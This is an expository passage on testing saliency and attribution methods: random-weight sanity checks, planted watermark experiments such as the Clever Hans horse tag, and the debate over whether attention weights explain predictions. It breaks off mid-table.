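The slopes in the saliency map are constant except at the edge, although nobody trained the weights. The map is accurate because it shows the function's true slopes. A network with random weights still depends on its input, and a faithful map of that dependence may well follow the edges.

### Signs and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues had made a stronger claim in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They found that random and trained networks gave visually and quantitatively similar explanations. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, traced the similarity to how the team had compared the maps.

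Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of them a score of zero, whatever the network. Once the team had taken absolute values, those pixels shared the lowest rank in both maps. If a fraction $q$ of the scores are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the rank correlation is

$$\frac{3q}{3q+(1-q)^2},$$

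which is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are. Two maps with nothing else in common would therefore look almost identical by this measure. With the signs kept, the black pixels fall in the middle of the ranking and no longer raise the correlation, which dropped to zero as the weights became random.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still took absolute values, the correlation levelled off at about 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is a factor in its score and is the same for both networks. When they multiplied the images by random numbers, with no network involved, they got an average correlation of 0.42.

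Whether this remainder is a fault depends on what the scores are meant to measure. If someone replaced every coefficient in Jack's model with a random number, his age would still score zero, which is correct for a measure of contribution. The remainder becomes construct-irrelevant variance when someone sees the outline of a digit in a heatmap and concludes that the network has learned to recognise digits.

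Later experiments support the defence of Integrated Gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that do not modify gradients during backpropagation were sensitive to random weights. Guided Backprop, which does modify them, became the main subject of the dispute.

### When a good map should stay the same

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task biased the results. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a correct map for a random network might too. Photographs with a single object in the centre have the same problem. If the two maps match, the method may be ignoring the network, or both networks may depend on the same pixels.

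They therefore designed tasks on which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both were 99% accurate. Guided Backprop highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other, and neither map looked like a random network's. In another task, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. After training, Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso, while for a random network it highlighted both.

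The evidence is a set of example maps with no numerical comparison, and the trained network in the espresso task was right only about 77% of the time. Still, a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop ignores the network. Those cases do not help someone who has an ordinary photograph of one bird. If the trained network's map looks like a random network's map, she can't learn from it what training added, even if both maps are correct.

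In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reported that two tests gave conflicting results for Guided Backprop. It did worse than three gradient-based methods when they randomised the network's weights, but clearly better when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and measured how far the prediction fell. They give two reasons for thinking that the weight test is at fault.

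A faithful saliency map can stay partly the same when some of a network's weights are randomised. If the upper layers are randomised first, the lower layers are still intact. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive randomisation. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random unit, and one group is ten times as active as the other. The weaker group will contribute the larger total, in absolute value, only about 6% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original outputs, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

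Their other objection concerns SSIM. For two patches with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, it includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $C$ is a small constant. This is close to zero when the patches are uncorrelated. A "method" that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result in 2018 may have come from the noise.

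Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much these choices matter. They scaled each map by the root mean square of its scores, because the usual scaling by the minimum and maximum depends on a few extreme pixels. Then they randomised the weights of two photograph classifiers layer by layer, starting from either the output or the input. Randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, the level of guessing. The maps changed much more when the randomisation started at the input, and even those from Guided Backprop then changed clearly.

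Averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise made gradient-based methods look less sensitive to the weights, but hardly changed the result for Guided Backprop. The largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on the other, so noise explains a small part of the differences.

They also proposed a test that does not compare maps with each other. It measures how much the entropy $\xi$ of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread over different values, rises when the whole network becomes random:

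$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network})-\xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}.$$

By this measure, Guided Backprop ranks above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 order. The new ranking is not much more reliable. Hedström and colleagues included a control that assigns random scores and should always rank last, but in some settings it narrowly beat GradCAM, SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

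| Method | Result in 2018 | After the later work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes, but noise exaggerates its lead |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Changes, if the comparison keeps the signs |
| Guided Backprop | Hardly changes | Changes on suitable tasks, or when randomisation starts at the input |

The claim that Guided Backprop does not depend on the model was therefore too strong. The warning against judging maps by eye still holds, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the usual way of drawing heatmaps can discard information that the scores contain. None of the critics rejects the principle that a map should depend on the network it explains. Binder and colleagues accept the experiment as a yes-or-no test of this dependence and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass.

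### What a method proves by passing

All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when the weights became random, so all pass the yes-or-no test. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that this test is too weak to distinguish between the methods people use.

Passing the test proves only that the scores depend on the weights in some way. A faulty tool that calculated every gradient correctly but printed each one beside the wrong feature would pass, because its output would change completely with new weights. It would still be useless to Jack's doctor. Integrated Gradients can also pass, yet in the last section it gave the same score to a model whose output was rising at the input and to one whose output was falling. The test also doesn't check for target association, because a suppressor's score changes with the weights like any other feature's.

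Researchers sometimes conclude more from a pass than the test supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with its own saliency maps, finds that they change when the weights are random, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result is consistent with that claim, but it would be equally consistent with maps like the faulty tool's. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) describes the tests as assessments of faithfulness, but it concludes from its own results only that its method is sensitive to the weights, which is all those results can support.

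### Random networks as a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI has the same weakness, and that a network with random weights can serve as a control, as the salmon did. If an analysis finds a mechanism in such a network, which has learned nothing, finding one in a trained network is not evidence of learning.

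The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, summarised each layer's activity in a number of components, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 50 such results per 1,000 comparisons. The researchers deliberately left out the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, and noted that they would not expect correlations this weak to remain significant after it.

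The correction would not remove a second finding, that a simple classifier trained on the random network's activity could predict the sentiment better than chance. This is probably not a fluke. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a classifier may still be able to pick up the trace of a word like "awful". The appropriate comparison is then with other random networks. If $B$ random networks go through the same analysis and $k$ of them do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

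$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

A comparison with 20 random networks can give a p-value just below 0.05. In a test with 100 random networks and 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than chance, but none did significantly better than the random networks.

These experiments tested classifiers of a network's internal activity, not attribution scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests testing attribution scores the same way, using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the features. That would be a mistake if we want to know whether the scores describe the model. Suppose we replaced the coefficients of Jack's model with random ones 100 times. The gradient would match the effect of a one-unit change perfectly in every random model, as it does in the real one. So $k$ would be 100, the p-value would be 1, and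 the gradient would fail the test despite describing every model correctly.

Comparing a network's saliency map with those of random networks is a suitable test of claims about what the network has learned. For example, if a trained network's map puts 60% of its total score on a bird, but the maps of 100 random networks put between 50% and 65% there, the 60% is not evidence that training taught the network to find birds. Other controls are narrower. Randomising one block of layers, for example, tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.

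### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail, and attribution scores are open to all of them:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the random seed, the sample or the settings, as some SHAP rankings did when the background rows changed. Uncorrected multiple comparisons also belong here.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as LIME's linear model would if the function curved sharply near the input.
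- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim: the number is correct but answers another question, as when business researchers read SHAP values as effects in the world.

The paper considers non-identifiability the deepest of these, because more data and better statistics do not cure it. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simple model that answers questions $q$ about the network, and measures its expected error over the questions that matter to the user:

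$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $D$ is the size of the error. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted candidates has the lowest expected error.

The paper's example is a network in which two internal units each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is on. The same thing can happen with input features. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either Jack's heart rate or his blood protein is high, and in the hospital's records the two are always high together. Three explanations predict every alarm in the records: the model uses heart rate, it uses the protein, or it uses both. The first two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't decide between them. But if the hospital gives the model one record in which only the protein is high and another in which only heart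 rate is high, the model raises an alarm for each, and only the explanation that names both features predicts both alarms. Testing the model on more records can never add to the set of explanations that fit exactly. If several remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the method returns.

The paper also cites experiments in which researchers altered images to change the saliency map almost however they liked while keeping the prediction the same. It concludes that the maps are not determined by the questions they are supposed to answer. That follows if the question is only what the network predicts. But a gradient measures the slope of the network's output at one point, and two images with the same prediction can have very different slopes. Each map may therefore describe the slope for its own image accurately, and the mistake would be to read either map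 as the reason for the prediction.

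## Watermarks and other planted features

Randomising a network's weights can show that importance scores depend on what the network learned, but not that the right features get high scores. To check that, researchers need a model whose important features they already know. One way to get one is to plant a feature by stamping a mark on the training images of one class, then confirm that the trained model relies on it. Researchers can then check whether the mark gets high scores. A fair test also needs a model that does not rely on the mark, because a method that highlights every mark would do perfectly on the first model.

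### The watermark in the horse pictures

In the best-known case, nobody had planted the mark on purpose. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two models that name the objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that uses statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately. Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the classifier they highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a photographer's source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and users of the benchmark had not noticed.

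The researchers then edited the pictures. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

They also grouped the heatmaps automatically by similarity, to avoid inspecting thousands by eye. Two of the four groups for horses consisted of pictures with a tag. The same procedure revealed a fault in the neural network that manual inspection had missed. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added to make the images square, and its output changed considerably when they padded the images differently.

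The edits prove that the classifier relied on the tag. The heatmaps were valuable because they suggested what to edit, and nobody would have thought of the tag otherwise. But one success cannot show how often a heatmap highlights a tag that the model ignores. The neural network's heatmap left the tag out, which is some evidence on this point, but the two heatmaps may differ because they were computed differently. According to the preprint *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the Fisher vector heatmaps used one rule for passing relevance down through the model (the epsilon rule), and those for deep networks used another (the alpha-beta rule).

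### Cats, dogs and a translucent logo

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar experiment with matched models. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a watermark consisting of a translucent logo with lettering appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained the same kind of convolutional network on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

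They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

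The confounded models clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer separated dogs from cats. Even a rule based only on the watermark would reach 0.80 on the confounded images.

Clark and colleagues then prepared every test image with and without the watermark and applied five attribution methods. These were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates SHAP values from gradients), relevance propagation with the epsilon rule and with the alpha-beta rule, and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backprop. For each heatmap they calculated the relative importance of the watermark,

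$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average absolute score of all pixels}}.$$

The logo and lettering cover 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, so a value of 2 means they receive about a quarter of the total score. The averages for dog pictures with the watermark were as follows.

| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | Models trained without watermarks |
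|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Relevance propagation, epsilon rule | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| Relevance propagation, alpha-beta rule | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter (uses no model) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

In the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods gave those pixels values between 0.97 and 1.24. The models that had never seen a watermark had the highest values. If the scores mainly reflected which features a model had learned to associate with dogs, the confounded models should have had the highest values.

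Across all three kinds of model, whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the watermark's relative importance. Whether the watermark was confounded or balanced in training explained only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect salience, meaning how strongly something stands out in the picture, and depend little on what the model learned.

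The 3% figure understates how sensitive the methods are to training. It leaves out the models trained without watermarks, and when Clark and colleagues included them, the training set explained between 8% and 31% of the variance. It also pools test images with and without the watermark, although the training set should make little difference when the watermark is absent. A rough estimate from the published means and standard errors is that, on watermarked images alone, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 12% of the variance for Integrated Gradients and about 20% for the alpha-beta rule.

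So the scores depend on what the models learned, but a user could hardly use this. Those percentages come from scores averaged over five networks, whereas a user normally has one network and nothing to compare it with. She could not conclude from a value of 1.8 that the network had learned a shortcut, since a network trained without the watermark would typically score higher.

### Edges, brightness and reversed colours

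The edge filter in the table, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours, gives values close to those of the attribution methods for the confounded and balanced models. Such a resemblance does not make a map wrong, as the random network in the last section showed. But a user who sees a bright watermark in a heatmap learns little beyond what she could see in the picture itself.

A watermark adds edges and also makes the image brighter. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues retrained the networks on images in which 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The images contained the same information, and the models were about as accurate as before. But for Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its pixels. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced models. Deconvolution and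 the alpha-beta rule still assigned higher values to watermarked pixels, so the two versions of relevance propagation gave opposite results.

For Integrated Gradients, the reversal follows from the formula. Each score is the pixel's difference from the baseline multiplied by an average gradient. The usual baseline is an image of zeros, which is black in the ordinary encoding and white in the reversed one. Suppose a watermark pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and an average gradient of 2 along the path from either baseline. Its score is $0.9\times 2=1.8$ against black and $(0.9-1)\times 2=-0.2$ against white, so its absolute score falls by a factor of nine. The epsilon rule has a similar property because it multiplies each weight by the input value, so an input of zero gets a score of zero.

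These scores measure contribution correctly, since a pale pixel differs a lot from black and only slightly from white. But they are a poor guide to what a network has learned, because a programmer's choice of how to store colours can change which parts of the picture look important.

A second study, by Clark and colleagues, tested brightness over the whole image. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, with hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The baseline version had the same distribution of lightness in every picture. The confounded models relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images.

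Darkness was as good a clue to an animal as brightness was to a vehicle, so a measure of what these models had learned should have treated the two alike. With four of the five methods, however, the lightness channel got a larger share of the score in brightened pictures and a smaller share in darkened ones, whatever the training data. Only Deconvolution showed the desired pattern, with lightness scores that rose in both kinds of altered picture for the confounded models and did not noticeably change for the others. But in the watermark study, it did no better than the other methods at distinguishing confounded from balanced models.

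### A model that had never seen a watermark

A high score for the watermark is a mistake only if the model does not depend on the watermark. The models trained without watermarks did depend on it to some extent. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones. Half of the images in both altered sets have a watermark, so the lower AUROC on confounded images suggests that the watermark did more than hide part of the animal. It may have pushed the output towards "cat", which would lower AUROC most when most of the watermarks are on dogs. A network can respond strongly to an unfamiliar feature because it was not trained to ignore it. A high score for the watermark could therefore be a correct measure of the model's dependence on it, even though the network had learned nothing about watermarks.

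The balanced models are a harder case for the methods, because their AUROC was 0.89 with or without watermarks. They may still have used the watermark's pixels to infer what the animal underneath looked like, as a model uses a suppressor variable to remove noise. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that "correcting" such a model would only make it worse.

Taking absolute values also discarded information that might have separated the models. Suppose four watermark pixels score +1, +1, +1 and +1 in one model, and +1, −1, +1 and −1 in another. Both have a total absolute score of 4, but the watermark pushes the first model towards "dog" by 4 points and leaves the second where it was. For Integrated Gradients, completeness guarantees that the signs carry this information. If $x$ is a picture, $x_w$ is the same picture with the watermark, and the baseline is the same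 for both, then

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x_w)-\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)=f(x_w)-f(x).$$

The sum of the signed scores therefore changes by exactly as much as the output, although some of the change may fall on pixels outside the watermark. Comparing the change in output with the change in the watermark's score for each picture would test model dependence more directly than the AUROC does.

The experiment therefore shows that a bright watermark in a heatmap is not enough to conclude that the model learned a shortcut. It does not show that the scores are independent of the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues' finding about the horse classifier also stands, since it rests on the edited pictures. Clark and colleagues note that they used only one type of network, kept the methods' default settings, and did not control the importance of the animals themselves, which may have scored higher than the watermark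 in some pictures.

### False alarms in medical images

An earlier paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), tested more directly whether each model relied on the planted mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, and for some networks they added a hospital tag to every training image in the pre-puberty group. They then added the tag to images that a network had placed in other age groups and counted how many it moved to the pre-puberty group. They classed a network as reliant on the tag if it moved more than 85% of them, and required a "normal" network to move fewer than 10%.

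They used the structural similarity index to compare the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag, and still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks shown the same tagged images. In a similar test on dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for normal networks (0.76) than for reliant ones (0.71). When the planted feature was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

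These false alarms are stronger evidence than the cat and dog heatmaps, but they are not conclusive, because a network can respond to a tag without changing its answer, and the 10% limit counts only changed answers. The similarity index is also a questionable measure. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested it on invented heatmaps and found that pure noise scored 0.965, while a perfect explanation scored 1.

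Cardozo and colleagues replaced the index with a prediction task. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 image networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to predict a network's group from its heatmaps, and tested it on networks left out of its training. With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99–100% on another. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for pictures from unrelated classes that did not contain the artefact, though the researchers could see no sign of the artefact in those heatmaps.

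So heatmaps can contain a good deal of information about a shortcut that people looking at them cannot see. But extracting that information required 140 training networks whose shortcuts the researchers already knew. A hospital with one network and an unsuspected tag has no such collection, and the experiment does not show that a classifier trained on one artefact would recognise another.

### Benchmarks with planted answers

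Planting a feature does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier benchmark of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal. The benchmark treated the background as the only correct region for a heatmap to highlight. But a network trained on those pictures could do well from the animal alone, so a heatmap that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

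Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the label. Then they altered every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark, blurring, changing the brightness or hue, or adding noise. A network that ignored the alteration would be right half the time on average. With 200 test pictures, its chance of reaching 95% accuracy would be less than one in $10^{43}$, so any network that accurate must have used the altered region. They counted that region as the correct explanation in unaltered pictures too, because a network can legitimately base its decision on the absence of a watermark.

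They trained 100 networks and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the score should then have fallen inside the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of the score inside regions that covered 40% of the picture. Its performance varied with the type of alteration, and it found larger watermarks more easily, although people need the most help with artefacts that are hard to see.

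Zhou and colleagues also let the original labels stay correct with probability $r$, so that the bird itself was informative again. A perfect model is right all the time with the alteration, at most a fraction $r$ of the time with the bird alone, and half the time with neither. The Shapley rule, applied to accuracy, then gives the alteration a share of at least

$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-r)\big]}{1-\tfrac12}=1.5-r,$$

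or 80% when $r$ is 0.7. The SHAP scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should. For the other alterations they showed no such trend.

For text, the team used beer reviews with random labels, and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Its attention weights determine how much each word counts when the network combines them. The articles received 8.6% of the total weight and made up 7.9% of the words, so the result was barely better than spreading the weight evenly. Rationale models did much better. They first select some of the words, then classify the review from those words alone, so the selection must contain whatever the prediction was based on. In most settings they picked the articles almost perfectly, but when half of each review contained articles unrelated to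 the label, they sometimes selected those as well.

Even random labels leave some doubt about the right answer. The accuracy of a network shows that it used something in the altered region, but not that it used all of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge, and found that it reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the ones in the centre. They therefore built networks by hand. Their main network names the most common foreground colour in a picture by counting pixels. Small groups of units output 1 if a pixel's red, green or blue value exactly matches the target and 0 if it does not. Another unit combines the three results,

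$$C=\max(0,\; I_R+I_G+I_B-2),$$

which is 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up the matches for each colour. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, and every foreground pixel matters equally by design.

In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024) tested twelve saliency methods on simple logic tasks. Their smallest datasets have eight inputs, each on or off. Two go into an AND gate, two into an OR gate and two into an exclusive-or gate, while the other two are idle. A final gate combines the three results. Because there are only 256 possible cases, they can list them all and know which inputs determine the output in each. For instance, if the final gate is an AND and one input of the first AND gate is off, that input determines the output by itself. They trained networks, kept those with perfect accuracy on held-out cases, and checked whether any needed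 input scored below an idle one. This happened in some cases with all twelve methods.

| Method | Altered bird photographs | Hand-built colour counter | Logical datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and its relatives | Best of five, but uneven | Finds the relevant pixels, but often gets their signs wrong | Average scores among the closest to a random forest's |
| Integrated Gradients | Not tested | Passes only if the baseline is the true background colour | Average scores among the closest to a random forest's |
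| LIME | Uneven | Depends on how the user divides the picture into regions | Not tested |
| GradCAM | Uneven | Finds pixels that count in favour of the answer | Less like the forest's |
| Permutation importance | Not tested | Not tested | Close to the forest's, with the most consistent ranking |

Even a small change in the baseline can make Integrated Gradients fail. The true background was almost black, with red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255, yet the method failed when Zhang and colleagues used pure black as the baseline. They had designed the network to behave unpredictably on colours outside its list, as trained networks often do on unfamiliar input, and pure black was not on the list. The scores therefore included the effect of changing an unfamiliar background into a familiar one, which is real but doesn't show how the network counts colours.

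Some of the apparent errors in the other two benchmarks may not be errors either. Accuracy depends only on which class a network chooses, but the methods explain the number behind the choice. If an idle input moves a network's output from 0.99 to 0.97, the answer is still "yes", but an accurate measure of model dependence should give that input a small score. In a photograph, thousands of such small scores add up. SHAP's 69% looks less bad on this view, because the average pixel inside the altered region scored about 3.3 times as high as the average pixel outside it. The hand-built network avoids the problem because its designers know its exact output for every picture.

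### From test networks to ordinary ones

Failing on a hand-built network shows that a method does not work for every network of that kind, but passing proves much less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones, and they did not test transformers, the design behind current language models. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested transformers, but only ones with two layers. None of the planted-feature experiments used models close to the size of the leading systems of 2026.

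Unlike most of the features that ordinary models use, planted marks are also usually confined to one place and easy to see. Clark and colleagues warn that a benchmark with conspicuous marks will overrate any method that favours conspicuous things, and they recommend planting features that blend into the picture. Real features also overlap and correlate with each other, so there may be no single region that should get all of the score.

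Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before interpreting a real model. The developer trains a network that is bound to use a known artefact, applies the planned method, and checks that it highlights the artefact. The cat and dog experiment shows that she should also train a network on data in which the same artefact is uninformative, measure how much the artefact changes that network's output, and check that the scores are low if the change is small. She can place some trust in a method that passes both checks, for artefacts of that type in similar pictures and networks. Once she suspects a particular tag, though, she can test it without a heatmap by pasting it onto some pictures and running the model, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari. Heatmaps are most useful for finding tags that nobody has thought of, and for those she has to assume that the dry run's results still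 apply.

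## Attention weights and the disagreement between methods

Planting a feature gives researchers a known answer to check the scores against. Users of ordinary models have no such answer, but they can test convergent validity by checking whether a second attribution method picks out the same features. Attention weights did badly on such a test in 2019, and researchers still disagree about what the result means.

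### What an attention weight measures

A network that processes text represents each word by a list of numbers, called its hidden state. An attention layer combines these states into a weighted average,

$$h_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t h_t,\qquad \alpha_t\ge 0,\quad \sum_t\alpha_t=1,$$

and in simple classifiers the prediction depends on the text only through this average. The network computes new weights $\alpha_t$ for every text. If "waste" has a weight of 0.6 in a film review, its state makes up 60% of the average. It is tempting to read the weights as importance, since every prediction comes with one for each word and they add up to 1.

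But the weight applies to the hidden state, which can contain information about other words. Suppose a network reads the text in both directions before the attention layer, so that every state in "a waste of time" reflects the whole phrase. Taken separately, the four states would give log odds of −3.0, −3.2, −3.1 and −3.1 that the review is positive. The log odds then stay between −3.2 and −3.0 whatever the weights, a probability of 4% or 5%. Moving all the attention from "waste" to "of" would barely change the prediction, but deleting "waste" would change all four states and might reverse it. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) argues that attention weights mean little when the states are this similar.

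### Jain and Wallace's two tests

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether attention weights give a faithful explanation, meaning one that shows why the model made its prediction. They reasoned that faithful weights should correlate with other importance scores, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

The first test compared attention with the gradient and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is missing. The measure of agreement was Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the averages, with a range where classes or tasks differed. Every word can affect every state in the bidirectional network, while each state in the averaging network depends only on its own word.

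| Texts | Attention and gradient, bidirectional | Attention and leave-one-out, bidirectional | Attention and gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| Posts on hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| News articles (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
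| Hospital notes, diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions about very short stories | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a text's many unimportant words could add noise and lower $\tau$. But the same noise should have affected the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores, and on average those two agreed considerably better than either did with attention.

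The high values for the averaging network result partly from how the gradient was calculated. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, which in that network makes a word's gradient equal to its attention weight multiplied by other factors. Leave-one-out scores come from running the model again without the word rather than from a gradient, and their agreement with attention was also higher for the averaging network, by about 0.375. So the mixing of words in the hidden states probably accounts for much of the difference.

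For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and left the states unchanged. The typical change in the output was often tiny, even when one word had most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for questions). In one negative film review, the original weights were highest for "waste", but a set that was highest for "was" gave the same output of 0.01. However, changing the weights did change the prediction for patients whom the model predicted to have diabetes, perhaps because a few words in the notes identify the disease almost by themselves.

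### What Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing and objected only to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights and states together, so it would not produce weights imposed from outside. The search for altered weights was also loosely constrained. A film review averages 179 words, and a two-class classifier reduces all their states to one number, so many sets of weights will give the same answer.

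They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. When they fixed every weight at the same value, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on the news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes. Altering attention and seeing no change is uninformative if attention makes no difference to performance, so they dropped the news articles and the sports posts. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. The attention weights for patients without diabetes varied a good deal between these networks, which makes the altered weights for that group less remarkable.

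Next, they took the weights from the trained network and used them in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help the simpler network.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
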